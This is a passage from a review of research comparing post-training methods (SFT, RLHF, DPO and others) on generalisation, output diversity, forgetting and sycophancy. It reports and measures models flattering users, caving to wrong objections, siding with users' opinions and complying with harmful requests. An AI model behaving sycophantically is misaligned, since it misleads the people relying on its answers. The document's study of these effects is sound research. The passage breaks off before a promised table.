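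A small gap can also mislead, because it may only reflect a low score on familiar prompts. A model that wins 10% of comparisons on those prompts can't lose more than 10 points. Kirk and colleagues therefore also compared the models' answers directly. On AlpacaEval, where the gaps were equal, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar prompts, which suggests a slight advantage in generalisation that the gaps did not reveal. The problem disappears if two models score equally on familiar prompts, because any difference between their gaps is then also the difference between their scores on unfamiliar ones.

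A small check of GPT-4 against human raters includes such a tie. The check used 25 texts from each summarising test, and two people judged every summary.

| Win rate against the reference summary | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, news | RLHF, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Human raters | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

By GPT-4's judgements, the two models tie on Reddit posts but RLHF is three times as successful on news, a difference that a test on Reddit posts alone would miss. The human raters saw no difference on news, and by their judgements RLHF has the larger gap between Reddit and news, 18 points against 10. With only 25 texts in each cell, chance could explain either pattern. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on about 70% of individual comparisons, which is close to how often human raters agree with each other on this kind of task. Even with that level of agreement,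 using GPT-4 instead of human raters changed which method appeared to generalise better.

The experiment also compares SFT with SFT followed by preference learning, and the second model's training used tens of thousands of extra human judgements. That model's higher scores show that the extra stage is useful, but not that it helps more than spending the same effort on more or better example answers would have.

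Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarising experiment with five sizes of another base model, OPT, training on one part of the Reddit data and testing on the rest. In one version, the training posts were short and the test posts long. A separate reward model scored the summaries. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, picking the best of 64 SFT summaries (rather than 16) again came first, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Results for SFT and RLHF generally varied little between random seeds. The advantage in absolute score therefore seems fairly robust for summaries, but the evidence for better generalisation rests mainly on Sequential Instructions.

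### Several preference methods side by side

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to more methods and kinds of behaviour. Besides SFT, PPO, DPO and best-of-16, it tested KTO and ORPO, two other forms of preference learning. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO uses the ordinary SFT loss plus a term that favours preferred answers, and needs no reference model. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, decided whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer in factuality, conciseness and other respects.

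The paper appeared in March 2026, but its main experiments use the same 2023 model, LLaMA 7B, and the same AlpacaFarm recipe for SFT as Kirk and colleagues. The two papers therefore do not provide independent evidence about how methods behave on different base models, and neither includes results for a current model. An appendix adds some results for Qwen2, which is newer than LLaMA 7B but also well behind current models.

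On familiar prompts, the methods had similar factuality scores. With ordinary random sampling, they matched or beat the reference answer between 74% and 80% of the time. They differed more on Sequential Instructions, where PPO scored 75%, SFT 76%, ORPO 81%, DPO 85% and KTO 86%. These differences don't separate imitation from preference learning, since PPO did no better than SFT. Answer length may also have contributed, because the definition of factuality included completeness, and DPO and KTO tended to write longer answers.

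DPO's longer answers made it less concise. On familiar prompts, it matched the reference for conciseness only 43% of the time, against 61% for SFT. But the longer answers also helped it do best on what the paper calls proactivity, which means adding an explanation or a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO has the best balance of conciseness and proactivity. That conclusion is hard to assess because the appendix contains two figures for PPO's conciseness on familiar prompts with low randomness, 64% and 31%. The lower figure may belong to an older PPO model also discussed in the paper.

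The safety results differ most. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, first on requests like those in the safety training data and then on a different set, DataAdvisor.

| Method | LLaMA 7B, familiar | LLaMA 7B, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, familiar | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 91.3% | 17.4% | 83.4% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 45.8% | 10.8% | 59.8% |
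| KTO | 4.0% | 34.3% | 1.7% | 15.8% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 42.1% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |

The SFT model was trained on no safety data, whereas the preference methods trained on a mixture that included about 10,800 examples contrasting a safe answer with an unsafe one. The first row therefore doesn't show that imitation is weaker. A fair test would also have trained the SFT model on the safe answers.

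Comparisons among the preference methods are more informative, since these methods shared their data. On LLaMA, DPO and KTO were only 2.5 points apart on familiar requests but 32 points apart on DataAdvisor, so testing only familiar requests would have missed nearly all of the difference. On Qwen2 the order reversed, and DPO complied with harmful requests far more often than KTO. The test therefore reveals a large difference between two models, but that difference is not a stable property of the two methods. The paper describes its trade-offs as consistent across the two base models, but these figures don't support that, since only ORPO's position behind DPO and KTO is the same on both.

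The training settings may explain part of this. For instance, DPO ran with β = 0.1 and KTO with β = 0.5, and the researchers adjusted PPO's KL penalty after seeing that some values led to too many needless refusals. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

To check the judge, three people assessed answers to 160 prompts. They agreed with it in 98% of cases on safety, 85% on proactivity and 78% on factuality, but only 63% on conciseness. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would often produce about 50% agreement. The answers also came from four models outside the comparison, one of them Llama 3.1 70B itself. The check therefore supports the safety results quite well but provides almost no support for the conciseness results.

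### What prompting alone can reproduce

If preference learning taught a model to give answers it could not otherwise have given, those answers would be good evidence of how it was trained. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested how closely a base model could imitate its fine-tuned version when given only a suitable prompt. They mainly used Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF. They asked one set of controversial questions and another set seeking advice, suggestions or opinions.

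They measured similarity by the share of word stems that two answers have in common. Two answers from the chat model to the same controversial question scored 0.36 on average. The researchers then drew five answers from the base model and took the one most similar to a chat answer:

| Prompt for the base model | Similarity to the chat model's answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.11 |
| Three example questions with human answers | 0.24 |
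| Similar questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 |
| Examples plus a summary of the answer to imitate | 0.31 |

On the advice questions, the prompt with the summary reached 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. Lake and colleagues conclude that training brings out behaviour the base model already had and adds little new.

The figures support a weaker version of this claim. The summary reveals much of the answer's content, so the prompt without it is the fairer test, and the gap remains wide with that prompt. The comparison is also between the best of five attempts and an average. On controversial questions, the average attempt with a summary scored only 0.25.

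Still, a few examples were enough to bring the base model's style much closer to the chat model's. This fits the exact solution for preference learning, which only changes how often a model gives answers that the reference model could already give. A single polite, well-organised and balanced answer is therefore weak evidence of any particular training method. Any signature of the method is more likely to be in how often the model gives each kind of answer, which an observer can estimate only by asking the same question many times.

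### Output diversity as a marker

The most popular candidate for such a signature is low variety. Observers have suspected since 2022 that RLHF makes models fall back on a few stock answers, partly because of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not in fact trained with RLHF. Raters' preferences could plausibly explain the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on such preferences makes those answers even more likely.

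In a controlled experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that a model's summaries of the same text were much less varied after RLHF than after SFT. They sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means that all are alike. For the largest OPT model, the score was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. A measure based on distinct sequences of words fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Summaries of different texts remained as varied as before, so this model had settled on roughly one summary for each text. On LLaMA, the same two measures also fell substantially, but a third, which counts contradictions between answers, barely changed.

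When Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0, the higher penalties produced worse and less varied summaries. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve variety, because it keeps the model closer to the SFT model. PPO probably stopped well short of the theoretical optimum in these runs, so a tester could not use that optimum to predict how varied a model's answers should be.

The effect also did not appear in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. They suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If a model copies another model's distribution, it also copies any lack of variety. The Reddit summaries, by contrast, were written by people. Janiak and colleagues, who used the same kind of instruction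 data, likewise found almost equal overall diversity for all their methods, between 0.46 and 0.49 on familiar prompts with ordinary sampling.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the best evidence that the training data matter at least as much as the method. It measures how much the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models vary in meaning at each training stage, on 15 tasks. The "Think" version learned in SFT from the reasoning of just two teacher models. The "Instruct" version continued from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, with data from a wider range of sources. A third group was trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

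| Share of the base model's diversity that remains | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity in both Think and Instruct, but much more in Instruct, which had more diversity before DPO. SFT on answers from two teachers reduced diversity more than either DPO stage did, and SFT on broader data then restored some of it. The Think model was as diverse after SFT alone as it was after DPO and reinforcement learning. An observer who took low diversity as a sign of preference learning would therefore have been wrong about the SFT checkpoint.

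Some of the lost variety came from the base models' many different wrong or irrelevant answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. Lake and colleagues found that base model answers containing information missing from the chat model's were usually not very helpful. The chat model also often presented both sides of a controversy in one answer, while the base model would argue for one side at a time. A measure that compares separate answers counts this only as a loss of variety.

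Further SFT can also hide a loss of variety that came from earlier training. Skobelev and colleagues took four small models already trained as assistants and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this fine-tuning, two answers from the same model to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some of the models began with more variety than human programmers and others with less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level. They prove that this must happen as a model approaches the distribution it is imitating. The probability that two answers match differs from the target distribution's by at most the square root of the KL distance between the two distributions, so a distance of 0.01 allows a difference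 of at most 0.1.

Diversity measures also don't show which answer a model favours. In the earlier example with one honest and one flattering answer, preference learning raised the share of flattering answers from 30% to 76%. The probability that two answers match rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, because the model had previously favoured the honest answer almost as strongly, giving it 70% of the time.

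## Does reinforcement learning generalise where imitation memorises?

Low variety is an unreliable sign of preference learning. Another proposed sign is how well a model performs when the rules of a task change. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches a model rules that it can apply in new situations, while SFT makes it memorise its training data.

Nearly all the experiments on this claim use RLVR. They apply to preference learning only by analogy, because in RLVR a program checks the answers, so the model does not learn raters' tastes or mistakes from the reward. The most direct evidence on preference learning is still the advantage that Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF on prompts with several connected steps.

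### Changing the rules of a card game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In the first, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. For a 3, a 4, a 6 and a king worth 10, one solution is (10 − 4) × 3 + 6. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The second task was to follow a route through a city. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", and the test required relative ones such as "left".

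Both models started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. One had more SFT, and the other had reinforcement learning with PPO.

| Test with the changed rule | Shared start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
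| Navigation from street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count correct single steps, not completed routes. Changing the task's appearance had a similar effect. When the models were trained on black suits and were tested on red ones, success rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

In the card game, the damage from SFT is clearer than the benefit from reinforcement learning. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from letting the model try again after feedback from the checking program. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new card rule by 6.0 percentage points, but with one round it improved performance by only 0.5. Reinforcement learning also depended on the right amount of SFT beforehand. Without any SFT, the model rambled so much that none of its output could be rewarded,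 and after far too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

### Following the old instructions

The model may have scored 1.3% because it kept answering "north" when the task required "left", not because it could no longer find its way. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to give the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead.

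After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar commands and none with the numbers. When the researchers kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old commands, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One varied the prompts, using four random words as the commands in each Sokoban example and several values for the face cards. The other added worked reasoning to the example answers. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

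| Training | Sokoban, familiar commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar rule | Cards, 11/12/13 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

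Varied prompts nearly solved the problem with the Sokoban commands but barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues used. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they credit prompt diversity with resolving the earlier failures. The new card rule introduces numbers above 10, which the training examples did not contain, and only step-by-step reasoning helped the model handle them.

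SFT with worked reasoning beat reinforcement learning in every column, even without varied prompts. In a test not shown here, where the commands were arbitrary symbols, it scored 22% against 55% for reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT model may have gained some of the benefits of reinforcement learning indirectly.

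### When to stop training

Jin, Luan and colleagues repeated the card experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) and tested many checkpoints. The Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, while its accuracy under the familiar rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning later recovered much of the loss. It beat the last SFT checkpoint, which Chu and colleagues had used for comparison, but never the best one. On two other tasks, one of them navigation, the best SFT checkpoint also beat the final model.

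This still leaves reinforcement learning with a practical advantage. The usual measures of training progress do not show the peak, so a developer would need a test with changed rules to know when to stop. Jin and colleagues suggest that SFT does harm because many hands of cards have several solutions. The SFT loss penalises a correct formula that differs from the example answer, whereas a checking program accepts both.

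When models imitate long worked reasoning, further training can improve rather than worsen their performance on other kinds of task. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, as earlier work would predict. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at both. Its score also rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on difficult science questions.

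Repetition mattered more than the number of examples. With training steps and batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 led to 46.8%.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since one trained models on narrow tasks such as the card game and the other on long solutions to varied mathematics problems. In either setting, which method appears to generalise better could depend on when training stops.

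The quality of the solutions mattered too. When Ren and colleagues used a different dataset with poorer solutions, the coding score fell to 20.4%, well below the base model's. Training on detailed reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised it to 43.8%, so the model seems to have learned habits, such as checking its work, that help outside mathematics. Weaker base models gained less and sometimes got worse, apparently because they copied the length of the solutions without the method. The trained models also complied with harmful requests more often.

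These experiments varied only SFT, so they show that it can generalise but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

### Matching the number of answers

Even careful comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT often use the same questions but different answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), for instance, used the same 47,000 mathematics problems for both methods, but the SFT model learned from a stronger model's solutions and the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the number of answers per problem usually differs too. Their reinforcement learning setup used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT normally uses one correct solution.

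They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset in two steps:

- With about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks.
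- With about 138,000, matching all the attempts, it drew level. Some 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but they may still have contained useful steps.

Imitation on a dataset of the larger size then outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of the dataset's solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest from Qwen3-14B. A developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to make this dataset, so the result doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning.

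The separate test scores suggest that some of the original gap came from answer format. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Guessing on this multiple-choice test would score about 10%, so the most likely explanation for the 1.1% is that the scoring program often found no answer in the expected form. On a planning test, however, SFT on one solution per problem from the reinforcement-learning model produced a score of 58.0%, higher than the 50.1% scored by the reinforcement-learning model itself.

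Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more solutions to coverage, meaning how many different methods of solving a problem the examples contain. They prove a theorem about this for a very simple network. Each question has K correct methods, but each test question allows only one. After reinforcement learning, the network almost always succeeds, whichever method the test requires. After SFT, it almost always succeeds if each required method makes up at least 1/log K of the example answers, but it succeeds at most half the time if each makes up 1/K or less.

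The theorem concerns large K, but as a rough illustration, the two thresholds at K = 100 are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods can each have a 22% share, so the theorem does not show that SFT could match reinforcement learning on all 100 methods. The guarantee for reinforcement learning also assumes the network initially treats all the methods alike. In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions, so a real model that starts with a favourite method may well keep it.

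The experiments fit the coverage explanation but do not prove it. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning avoids copying the most frequent patterns in the training data.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

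A recent result favours the original claim. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probability that an edit to a prompt would change its answer. They then asked it nine kinds of question about its own behaviour, including the kind it was trained on. On their scale, zero is the score of a simple rule based only on how the model usually behaves.

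| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.007 |
| SFT | −0.069 |
| SFT with updated labels | −0.105 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | +0.037 |
| Reinforcement learning with updated labels | +0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning, eight passes | +0.070 |

Every recipe that included SFT left the model worse than before, while all those that used only reinforcement learning improved it. On the stronger Qwen3-8B, SFT lowered the score from 0.108 to −0.019, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought it back to 0.104. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 0.129.

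The comparison is well matched in some respects, since both methods used the same training questions and labels. But the SFT models lost points mainly because they produced gibberish on unfamiliar kinds of question, which scored zero. The example answers they were trained on had all followed one rigid template. Reinforcement learning directly rewarded readability by giving the model a bonus for every answer in a readable format. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama by reinforcement learning on all the kinds of question, they attributed only 45% of its improvement to better predictions and the rest to more readable answers.

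The result is therefore good evidence that SFT on narrow data can damage other abilities, and that later reinforcement learning may not repair them. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model a more general understanding of its own behaviour. It also does not show whether SFT with varied templates would have failed in the same way.

### Why a model's own answers do less damage

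The best-supported explanation for such damage is how far training moves the model from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that matches it in being odd or even. Suppose the network is shown an even digit and initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio of "4" to "2", so the network answers "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25% of the time. If every SFT example says "2", the network learns to answer "2" every time. Both networks are now always right, but the KL distance from the starting network is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 after SFT.

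For the small network, the KL distance from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot of an older task. In language models, it accounted for 71%. At a given distance, the training method made little difference. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that kept the small network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

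An explicit KL penalty seems largely unnecessary for this effect. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, and *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning caused similar forgetting with and without it in most cases. Using fresh answers mattered more, as SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new example answers at the start of each pass through the data instead of only once before training.

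These findings concern whether a model keeps its old abilities, which differs from whether it can apply a new skill under changed rules. The two can overlap, because following unfamiliar instructions is itself an old ability, and the Sokoban model that ignored its new commands had partly lost it.

### Differences that remain after matching

The strong claim, that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT does not, has not held up. SFT has equalled or beaten reinforcement learning on most of the tasks that started the debate when given varied prompts, worked reasoning, enough solutions and a suitable stopping point. But no experiment here matched all of these conditions at once, and in the most successful SFT runs of both Lin and Hou, most or all of the example answers came from models trained by reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether SFT would do as well on equally varied answers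 from people, or from models trained without reinforcement learning.

The evidence is stronger that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT. Two research groups found this using the same prompts for both methods and comparing models that performed similarly on the new task. Testing for old abilities would still be a poor way to identify the training method, because SFT on regenerated answers shows much of the same benefit. If a model fails as soon as the wording of its instructions changes, a tester has reason to suspect narrow training data, but either method could have used such data.

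The analogy may not even group all preference-learning methods together, because RLHF with PPO trains on the model's current answers and DPO usually does not. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions and found that SimPO, a close relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. If training on human preferences between chat answers works the same way, a DPO model could resemble an SFT model more than an RLHF model in how much it forgets.

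## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Measuring sycophancy is a more direct test of preference learning than card games or mathematics, because raters' preferences could produce it. If people like to hear that they are right, a model trained on their preferences should learn to tell them so. Comparing checkpoints from each stage of training can show when the behaviour appears.

### The case against the raters

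The best-known evidence for this account is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They tested five AI assistants on four kinds of free-form task and found all five consistently sycophantic. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and selecting for a high reward sometimes made answers less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contributed to the sycophancy.

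An older result already fitted this account badly. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked a question to which those opinions were relevant. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large base models in this test already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed that tendency. But a 2023 rerun of part of the test on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy, so it was in dispute whether base models are sycophantic before RLHF.

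The bias in the preference data also looks weaker than it first did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common and the size of the difference varies between datasets. The largest differences often occur where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

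### When optimisation makes a model more agreeable

A weak bias could still matter, because preference learning can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens, starting from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty.

Take a question in which the user says something false, so that every answer either agrees or corrects. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before preference learning. Let A be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, and C the same average over the correcting ones. Then

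change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z

where Z = pA + (1 − p)C. In the earlier example with one honest and one flattering answer, p is 0.3, A is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and C is 1. The formula gives 0.21 × 6.39 / 2.92 ≈ 0.46, which is the rise from 30% to 76%.

The direction of the change depends only on whether A is larger than C. If the reward model always scores corrections higher, preference learning makes the model less sycophantic. The size of the change also depends on p. Under the same reward, a model that initially agrees with the false claim 0.1% of the time ends up agreeing only 0.7% of the time, so a biased reward adds little sycophancy to a model that rarely agreed at the start.

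The strength of the training can also reverse its effect on sycophancy, because the highest rewards dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth is excellent and scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5 for corrections. With a strong KL penalty (β = 10), the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 31%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it falls from 30% to 7%, because the few excellent corrections dominate the average.

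Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are awful and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections. Extremely weak training would slightly reduce agreement. Stronger training (β = 1) would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 37%, because it nearly eliminates the awful ones and keeps the rest.

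To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an objection, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models trained on human comparisons scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect on a benchmark therefore depends on its mix of questions.

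The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, which may have changed their tone as well as their content, and reward models may simply score an encouraging tone higher. One of the sample questions asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is not really an error.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is β · log(A/C) when A is larger than C, and zero otherwise. In the flattery example it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which cancels the flattering answer's advantage, so the model flatters 30% of the time, as the starting model did. Among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected model has the smallest KL distance from the ordinary RLHF model. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable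 detector of agreement with false claims.

The correction also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the model had before preference learning. The theorem does not determine how much that is, so it has to be measured.

### Three open models, checkpoint by checkpoint

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy by running three existing benchmarks on checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. The models were Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

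- SycEval uses mathematical and medical questions. The user proposes a wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper, either before the question or after the model's reply. The score is the share of these attempts that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- The opinion test is the one from 2022 with the biographies. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, and 50% is neutral.
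- ELEPHANT uses requests for advice, statements with questionable assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An LLM judge checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

The scores in the table are percentages. The preference stage was DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a closely related method, for SmolLM3. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through RLVR, while SmolLM3's developers merged two checkpoints to make the final model.

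| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
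| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after the preference stage and at least 85% of the final score. The preference stage raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of these were for Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every benchmark. Across all nine rows, the score rose by an average of about a quarter of a percentage point.

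The 92% figure understates the importance of the preference stage, at least on the opinion test. A model with no tendency either way would score 50% there, so bias is better measured as the distance from 50. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 after DPO, so the SFT checkpoint was 83% as biased as the DPO checkpoint. For Olmo 3, the SFT checkpoint was only 68% as biased as the final model.

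Most of Olmo 3's increase on that test came after preference learning. RLVR raised its score by 11.7 points, the largest rise in the table for any stage after SFT, and on political questions the model went from siding with the user 75% of the time to 93%. This is odd because RLVR is supposed to reward checkable answers. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, however, an LLM judge also scored open-ended chat during the final stage. If the version tested here was trained similarly, the rise may still come from judged preferences, even though the stage is called RLVR.

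### One model, different verdicts

The benchmarks often give conflicting results for the same training stage of the same model. DPO lowered Tülu 3's sycophancy score by 5.8 points on SycEval, raised it by 7.2 on the opinion test and barely changed it on ELEPHANT. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks could conclude that DPO had made the model less sycophantic, made it more sycophantic or had little effect. Over its whole training, SmolLM3 improved by 23 points on SycEval but worsened by 20 on the opinion test.

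Results also conflict within benchmarks. On SycEval, SFT reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in on mathematics questions from 55% to 28%, but increased it on medical questions from 61% to 80%. The combined rate fell, but this depended on which questions the model initially answered correctly, since only a correct answer can turn into an incorrect one. The published rates imply that mathematics made up about a third of the base model's scored cases and more than half of the SFT checkpoint's. With the base model's mix, the SFT checkpoint would have scored about 62%, above the base model's 59%.

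ELEPHANT's combined score leaves out the measures on which preference learning had the largest effects. On the Reddit posts, DPO made Olmo 3 avoid direct guidance more often (84% of replies, up from 66%) but accept the poster's framing less often (71%, down from 88%). Tülu 3 also came to avoid direct guidance more often (83%, up from 67%). These increases are large, although it is debatable whether avoiding direct guidance is sycophancy or ordinary caution about strangers' quarrels.

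A stricter test used posts from the same forum where the community had blamed the poster. The model had to say in one word whether the poster was in the wrong. SmolLM3 sided with the poster 82% of the time after SFT and 54% after the preference stage. Less than half of this drop came from an increase in replies with no clear verdict, which counted as not sycophantic.

### Whether the user names an answer

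The wording of the user's objection is another source of disagreement. Blank and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. Eleven wordings of the objection, such as "Are you sure?", named no alternative, and six named a specific wrong option. The table gives the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.

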